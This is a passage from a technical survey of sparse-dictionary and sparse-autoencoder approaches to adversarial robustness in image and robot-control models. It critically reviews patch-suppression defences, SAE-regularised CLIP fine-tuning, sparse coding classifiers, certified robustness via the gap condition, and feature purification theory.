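The changes also differ greatly in size. In half of the edited ImageNet-100 images, more than 11.5% of the area changed by over 20/255 in at least one colour. A typical pixel attack may change every pixel, but by no more than 8/255. CLIP's text features are stable across fonts and surfaces, but none of these studies tested whether a change of 8/255 could activate them on a picture without text, or switch them off on a picture of a sticky note. The results show that a dictionary can isolate a human concept that affects CLIP's answers, but they are not evidence that its features would resist PGD.

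Even defences against written words in images haven't been tested with adaptive attacks. Hufe and colleagues argue that they couldn't construct one because adding text isn't differentiable. An attacker could still try many fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever combination fools the defended model. The transcoder study lists handwriting, extreme warping and very low contrast as plausible ways around its defence.

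### Adversarial patches in robot control

Adversarial patches fall between written words and invisible changes, because people can see them but may find no meaning in their pattern. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a patch attack as replacing the pixels in one region of the image, with no need to keep the change small.

Horiba and colleagues, whose detector flagged noise patches as readily as real attacks, also tested a defence for two models that control a robot arm from camera images and instructions, π0.5 and SmolVLA. They switched a patch on and off during ten runs and looked for the SAE feature whose activation followed it most consistently. When the detector raised an alarm, they subtracted part of that feature's contribution from every token:

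$$h' = h-\lambda\, z_j\, d_j .$$

Here $h$ is a token's activation vector, $z_j$ the feature's activation, $d_j$ the feature's direction and $\lambda$ the suppression strength. In the main tests $\lambda$ was between 0.2 and 0.3, so most of the feature's contribution remained.

Horiba and colleagues tested π0.5 with both a patch optimised to disrupt the robot and an ordinary picture of a robot gripper. The patch appeared in either 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames each. The table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed.

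| Model and patch | Intervals | No defence | Suppression after an alarm | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, optimised | 3 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, optimised | 10 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| SmolVLA, optimised | 3 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| SmolVLA, optimised | 10 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| π0.5, gripper picture | 3 | 30.4 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, gripper picture | 10 | 4.4 | 33.6 | 0.0 |

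The defence's gains against the optimised patch are small. Each main result comes from 500 runs, and if the runs are independent, only the rise from 26.0% to 32.4% is clearly larger than chance would explain. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, the defence lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%.

Constant suppression reduced success without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2% in π0.5 and from 41.4% to 19.0% in SmolVLA. The feature that follows the patch must therefore also carry information the robot needs, or point in a direction that overlaps with it. Even with the detector in place, SmolVLA's success without an attack fell to 36.6%.

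The defence worked far better against the gripper picture. Horiba and colleagues don't name the suppressed feature, but one possible explanation is that the picture activates a feature for the robot's own gripper. If so, removing it briefly would stop the robot from reacting to a false gripper, but removing it all the time would hide the real one. This would resemble the typographic case, in which an attack activates an accurate feature in the wrong circumstances. This explanation is only a guess based on one model, and the low starting point of 4.4% also left more room for improvement. Suppressing some randomly chosen features also helped against the optimised patch, though less than suppressing the selected one.

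### Holding features fixed during fine-tuning

Another approach uses the dictionary during training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs but often less accurate on other kinds of images, such as sketches. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAE-FT, a method meant to prevent this loss of accuracy by penalising changes to the set of active dictionary features.

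They trained an SAE on the original CLIP's final image representations, with 2,048 features of which 16 are active per image, and then froze it. During fine-tuning, they added this penalty to the classification loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\|\Delta r-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k:\,z_k^0=0}|z_k| .$$

$\Delta r$ and $\Delta z$ are the changes in the representation and in its feature activations since fine-tuning began, $z_k^0$ is the original activation of feature $k$, and $p$ is the number of features. The sum penalises activating features that were silent before. Because exactly 16 features are active at a time, a feature can drop out only if another replaces it, so the penalty also discourages losing features. The model can still make existing features stronger or weaker. In one example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner.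 After fine-tuning, both features were still active, but "pirate ship" had become stronger than "schooner".

In the first term, $\Delta r-W_{\text{dec}}\Delta z$ is exactly the change in the error $r-\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the SAE's reconstruction. The term therefore stops fine-tuning from changing the part of the representation that the SAE doesn't capture. Morelli and colleagues describe it as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary's directions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 2,048 directions in a 512-dimensional space almost certainly span all of it.

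The table compares SAE-FT with three alternatives in CLIP ViT-B/16. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The plain penalty is $\lambda\|\Delta r\|_2^2$, which keeps the representation close to the original without using a dictionary. Shifted accuracy is the average over four sets: artistic renditions, hard photographs, sketches and a newly collected ImageNet test set.

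| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images | Original features still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| Plain penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT clearly improves on ordinary fine-tuning, but the plain penalty does almost as well. Most of the benefit evidently comes from keeping the representation near its original value, as Morelli and colleagues acknowledge. The dictionary's best result was on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that the original CLIP classifies badly. On shifted images, SAE-FT had a macro-averaged F1 score (which gives every species equal weight) of 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty. On satellite images, the two methods tied at 42.8%.

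The result also depends heavily on the SAE. Accuracy on the hard photographs fell from 52.6% to 46.3% with 32 active features instead of 16, and to 48.3% when the dictionary was doubled to 4,096 features. The plain penalty reached 52.4%. Morelli and colleagues didn't adjust the penalty's strength for these SAEs, which may explain part of the drop. If the original features were a natural set of concepts that fine-tuning ought to preserve, the method would probably be less sensitive to the size of the dictionary.

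SAE-FT doesn't target adversarial attacks, and none of the test images were adversarial. Its penalty on new features would not affect any brittle feature that the original CLIP already used. Fine-tuning could even strengthen such a feature if it helped classify ImageNet photographs.

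## Classifiers built on a sparse code

SAE-FT uses a dictionary during training but not when the finished model classifies images. A classifier can also work from the sparse code itself, which lists the active dictionary features and their strengths. Sparsity might give some protection, because a change spread thinly over many features could leave all of them below their thresholds. Researchers built several such classifiers between 2018 and 2020, mostly for small images, and that work is now mainly of historical interest. A 2025 design applies the idea to ResNets.

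### Solving for the code or reading it off

An SAE computes its code in one pass through the encoder. Sparse coding, the older method, has no encoder. For each input $x$, it searches for the code $z$ that minimises $\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. A standard solver, ISTA, repeats the step

$$z^{t+1}=\mathcal{T}_{\eta\lambda}\big(z^{t}+\eta\,D^\top(x-Dz^{t})\big).$$

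The leftover $x-Dz^t$ is the part of the input that the current code doesn't reconstruct. Each step compares this leftover with every feature's direction and adjusts the activations with step size $\eta$. The function $\mathcal{T}$ then moves each activation towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero.

Suppose two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.6, the input is exactly the first direction, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 1. Starting from zero, the first step gives activations of 0.9 and 0.5, so interference makes the second feature seem to be active although it is absent. An SAE with the same directions in its encoder and a bias of −0.1 would output these values. But the two features together overshoot the input, so the solver's second step lowers the activations to 0.6 and 0. After seven steps they settle at 0.9 and 0.

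A trained encoder can do better than this but still usually misses the best code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the shortfall the amortization gap. Some attacks on an SAE feature may therefore exploit encoder errors that a solver would not make.

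*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argued that iterative solving can resist input noise that a single pass would amplify, if the directions overlap little. But attackers can target solvers too. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025), LISTA, a version of ISTA with learned weights, was more sensitive to attacks than plain ISTA.

### Deep sparse coding

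*Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) tested a model with several sparse coding layers. Features that represent the same part of the input suppress each other, and higher layers send feedback to lower ones, so detecting a dog can suppress lower-level cat features. The model learned to reconstruct photographs of faces together with images of the people's written names. A linear classifier then used the 512 top-level activations to decide whether a photograph showed the actor Halle Berry. One unit responded so selectively to her that a threshold on its activation alone classified nearly 85% of the 150 test images correctly.

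The attack used an iterated form of FGSM against a different network, DenseNet121. The altered images made four other ordinary networks much less accurate but hardly affected the sparse coding model or its Halle Berry unit. However, the attack did not target the sparse coding model itself. The four ordinary networks also had more in common with DenseNet121 than the sparse coding model did, since all five started from ImageNet weights and then trained on the same faces. Springer and colleagues state no perturbation budget. They acknowledge that attacks succeeded once they estimated the sparse coding model's own gradient by changing one pixel at a time.

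They also measured how far each network's activations moved relative to their usual spread. The sparse coding model had the lowest value under attack, 0.05, compared with 0.08 to 0.68 for the ordinary networks. But InceptionV3, the network with 0.08, had the same value under random noise, which reduced its accuracy much less than the attack did. Average movement is therefore a poor predictor of whether a perturbation will change a network's answer.

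### Keeping only the largest coefficients

In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) placed a fixed dictionary of wavelets in front of the classifier. These wavelets are small, localised patterns that are orthogonal to each other, so finding the code takes no search. The front end keeps the $K$ largest of $N$ coefficients, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the image.

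For linear classifiers with random weights, a front end that keeps only $K$ of $N$ coefficients provably reduces the effect of an attack to about $K/N$ of its original size if the attacker ignores the front end. Keeping 2% of the coefficients would make the attack about 50 times weaker. The reduction is smaller if the attacker takes the front end into account, and the protection then depends on the patterns in the code being localised.

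In a test on handwritten 3s and 7s with a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attack reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0.25%. With a sparse front end, accuracy was 98.37% against an attacker who ignored the front end and 95.37% against one who knew about it. A second test used all ten digits, a small convolutional network and a budget of 0.2. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 5.12% without the front end and 61.04% with it. On clean digits, the front end lowered accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points.

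The PGD attack was adaptive. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three ways of passing gradients through the step that selects coefficients and reported the most damaging. Still, one-step FGSM left 85.35% accuracy, so accuracy depended heavily on the attack, and a better attack might lower it further. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar benefit for handwritten digits with learned patterns. FGSM at a budget of 0.1 left accuracy above 95% with sparse principal components and below 80% with ordinary ones.

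The theory behind the front end assumes that an attack doesn't change which $K$ coefficients are largest. This held approximately for most images, but the clean and attacked sets overlapped by almost the same amount whether the defence failed or succeeded. Evidently, an attack can change the answer by changing the strengths of features that stay active, so keeping the same features active isn't enough.

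### The gap condition

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) proved a guarantee that covers both problems for learned dictionaries whose directions may overlap. The model solves for an image's sparse code and passes it to a linear classifier. Training adjusts the dictionary and the classifier together.

In the solution, a feature is silent if its direction overlaps with the leftover by less than $\lambda$. The encoder gap $\tau$ is the margin by which all but a chosen number of features stay below that limit. If the input moves by a distance $\nu$, the leftover moves by no more than $\nu$. So if the gap between active and silent features is large enough, a small change cannot bring in new ones. The predicted class is certain to stay the same if

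$$\nu\;\le\;\min\Big\{\frac{\tau}{2},\;\frac{\rho\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c}\Big\}.$$

$\rho$ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and $c$ is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes. $\eta_s$ measures how far small groups of directions are from being at right angles, and is 0 when they all are. The first term limits which features can be active, and the second keeps changes in their strengths from overturning the answer. (A weakly active feature may still fall silent.)

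In the two-feature example, the final leftover is 0.1 times the first direction, so it overlaps with the second by 0.06. The limit is 0.1, so the gap is 0.04, and the condition guarantees that the second feature stays off for movements up to 0.02. The smallest movement that switches it on is 0.05, so the guarantee is cautious.

A certificate of this kind holds for every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones. On artificial data, PGD changed no labels inside the certified radius. On 200 handwritten digits, a model with 256 features had certified accuracy comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by taking a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. But the certified radius can never exceed $\lambda/2$, which was 0.1 and 0.15 in the two models that Sulam and colleagues trained, with inputs of length at most 1. A larger $\lambda$ allows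 a wider gap but makes the code cruder, which can reduce accuracy.

A similar calculation is easy for an SAE. If an inactive unit is $g$ below its threshold, switching it on requires changing the activation vector by at least $g$ divided by the norm of the unit's encoder row. However, this bound covers only changes to the SAE's input, which comes from deep inside a network. A tiny change in the pixels can move that vector a long way, so features could be easy to attack through the image even when these gaps are wide.

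### Dictionary layers in a ResNet

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested networks in which every convolutional layer solves for a sparse code in a few iterations. In an existing ResNet-18 design of this kind, sparsity protected against random noise and attacks made for other models, but not against adaptive PGD. With its sparsity tuned, the network classified 33.43% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the heaviest noise but only 0.13% under PGD at 8/255.

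They blame the squared reconstruction error, which lets a few large errors dominate the code. An error of 10 counts 100 times as much as an error of 1. Their elastic layers add the absolute error, under which it counts only 10 times as much:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\frac{1-\beta}{2}\|x-Dz\|_1+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Here $D$ is the layer's convolutional dictionary, and each layer learns its own $\beta$. They then combined the layers with several methods of adversarial training. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

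| Adversarial training method | Normal layers | Earlier dictionary layers | Elastic layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.14% | 43.70% | 52.90% |
| TRADES, setting 2.0 | 36.40% | 34.90% | 47.20% |
| TRADES, setting 0.2 | 19.00% | 15.30% | 28.10% |
| PORT | 55.14% | 54.00% | 56.30% |
| HAT | 53.16% | 54.30% | 59.07% |

The earlier dictionary layers lowered accuracy in three of the five cases, while the elastic layers raised it in all five. The gain was smallest, at 1.2 points, with PORT, the strongest method without a dictionary. With HAT, clean accuracy also rose, from 85.95% to 86.84%. Most of the dictionary networks' scores are exact tenths of a percent, which suggests that AutoAttack ran on 1,000 images. If so, chance could easily explain the gain with PORT, but not the larger gains.

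The attacks on the elastic layers were adaptive, but there are signs that PGD was too weak. Accuracy under PGD was still 12.45% at a budget of 64/255, a quarter of the full pixel range. For the HAT version at 32/255, accuracy was 13.69% under PGD but only 2.10% under AutoAttack. Hou and colleagues checked whether the thresholding step was hiding useful gradients by replacing its gradient with a simple approximation, and accuracy hardly changed. However, their solver also reduces the weight of large errors at each iteration, and the check left the gradient of that step unchanged. An attack designed around the reweighting would be a useful further test.

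The design supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it. The attack results for the elastic layers all come from adversarially trained networks, and the best, 59.07%, is well below the 70.69% of the top CIFAR-10 model listed in *Auto-ART*, though leading models tend to be larger and train on a lot of generated data. Hou and colleagues also found that attacks moved the activations less in elastic layers than in the earlier kind, especially deep in the network. They didn't examine what individual features respond to, so it isn't known whether the more stable codes are also easier to name.

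### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives one theoretical reason why sparse structure alone doesn't protect a classifier. It analyses a two-layer network trained on artificial data. Each input combines about $k$ active directions out of $d$ orthogonal ones, plus noise, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the active features.

They proved that ordinary training gives almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none under small attacks, even with unlimited data. Ignoring constants, many neurons end up with weights of the form

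$$w\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}\pm M_{j'} .$$

$M_j$ is one true feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture. It contains a small amount of every other feature, each with a sign that depends on the class it supports. The mixture builds up because gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights towards anything that correlates with the label, including the sum of all the evidence.

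Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 25 are active with strengths of 0.2 or −0.2, so the input has length 1. Each of the other features enters the mixture with weight 0.0025. On a clean input, the signs mostly cancel, and the mixture typically changes the neuron's reading by about 0.0025. An attack of length 0.1 that adds a small amount of every feature changes it by 0.025, ten times as much. The attack shifts many neurons in the same way at once, which together can change the answer.

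Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the main part of each feature almost unchanged. In this theory, the original features were mostly right, and robustness requires cleaning them rather than replacing them. The mixtures form without superposition, since the true directions are at right angles. Because the vulnerable direction doesn't depend on the network's random starting weights, the same attack works on separately trained networks.

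Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They froze the lower layers of a robust ResNet-34 and retrained the rest, first in the ordinary way and then adversarially. After ordinary training, accuracy under attack was 0% despite the robust lower layers. Adversarial training raised it to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. The directions changed little partly because adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights and stopped as soon as the network was robust enough.

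A second test, closer to dictionary learning, treated a layer's learned weights as a dictionary and used a sparse coding solver to rebuild 100 images from them. The images needed fewer active features when the features came from a robust network than when they came from an ordinary one. The robust first-layer features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, could rebuild images with about 4% of the features active on average. Attack patterns made for ordinary networks needed more of the robust features than those made for robust networks, as one would expect if attacks on ordinary networks exploit dense mixtures.

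These results fit the theory but do not show that the mixtures are the cause. Photographs are mostly smooth, so if adversarial training makes a network's features smoother, that alone could let them rebuild photographs more sparsely. Smoothing the ordinary network's features and repeating the reconstruction would show how much of the difference in sparsity remains. The lower SAE error on robust networks has a similar problem.

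For SAEs, the theory predicts that a "stripes" feature should have nearly the same direction in an ordinary network and in an adversarially trained copy of it. Only the ordinary network's version should also respond to a faint pattern made of many other features. Researchers could test this by using the joint dictionary that Bereska and colleagues proposed and attacking the matching features in both networks with the same budget.
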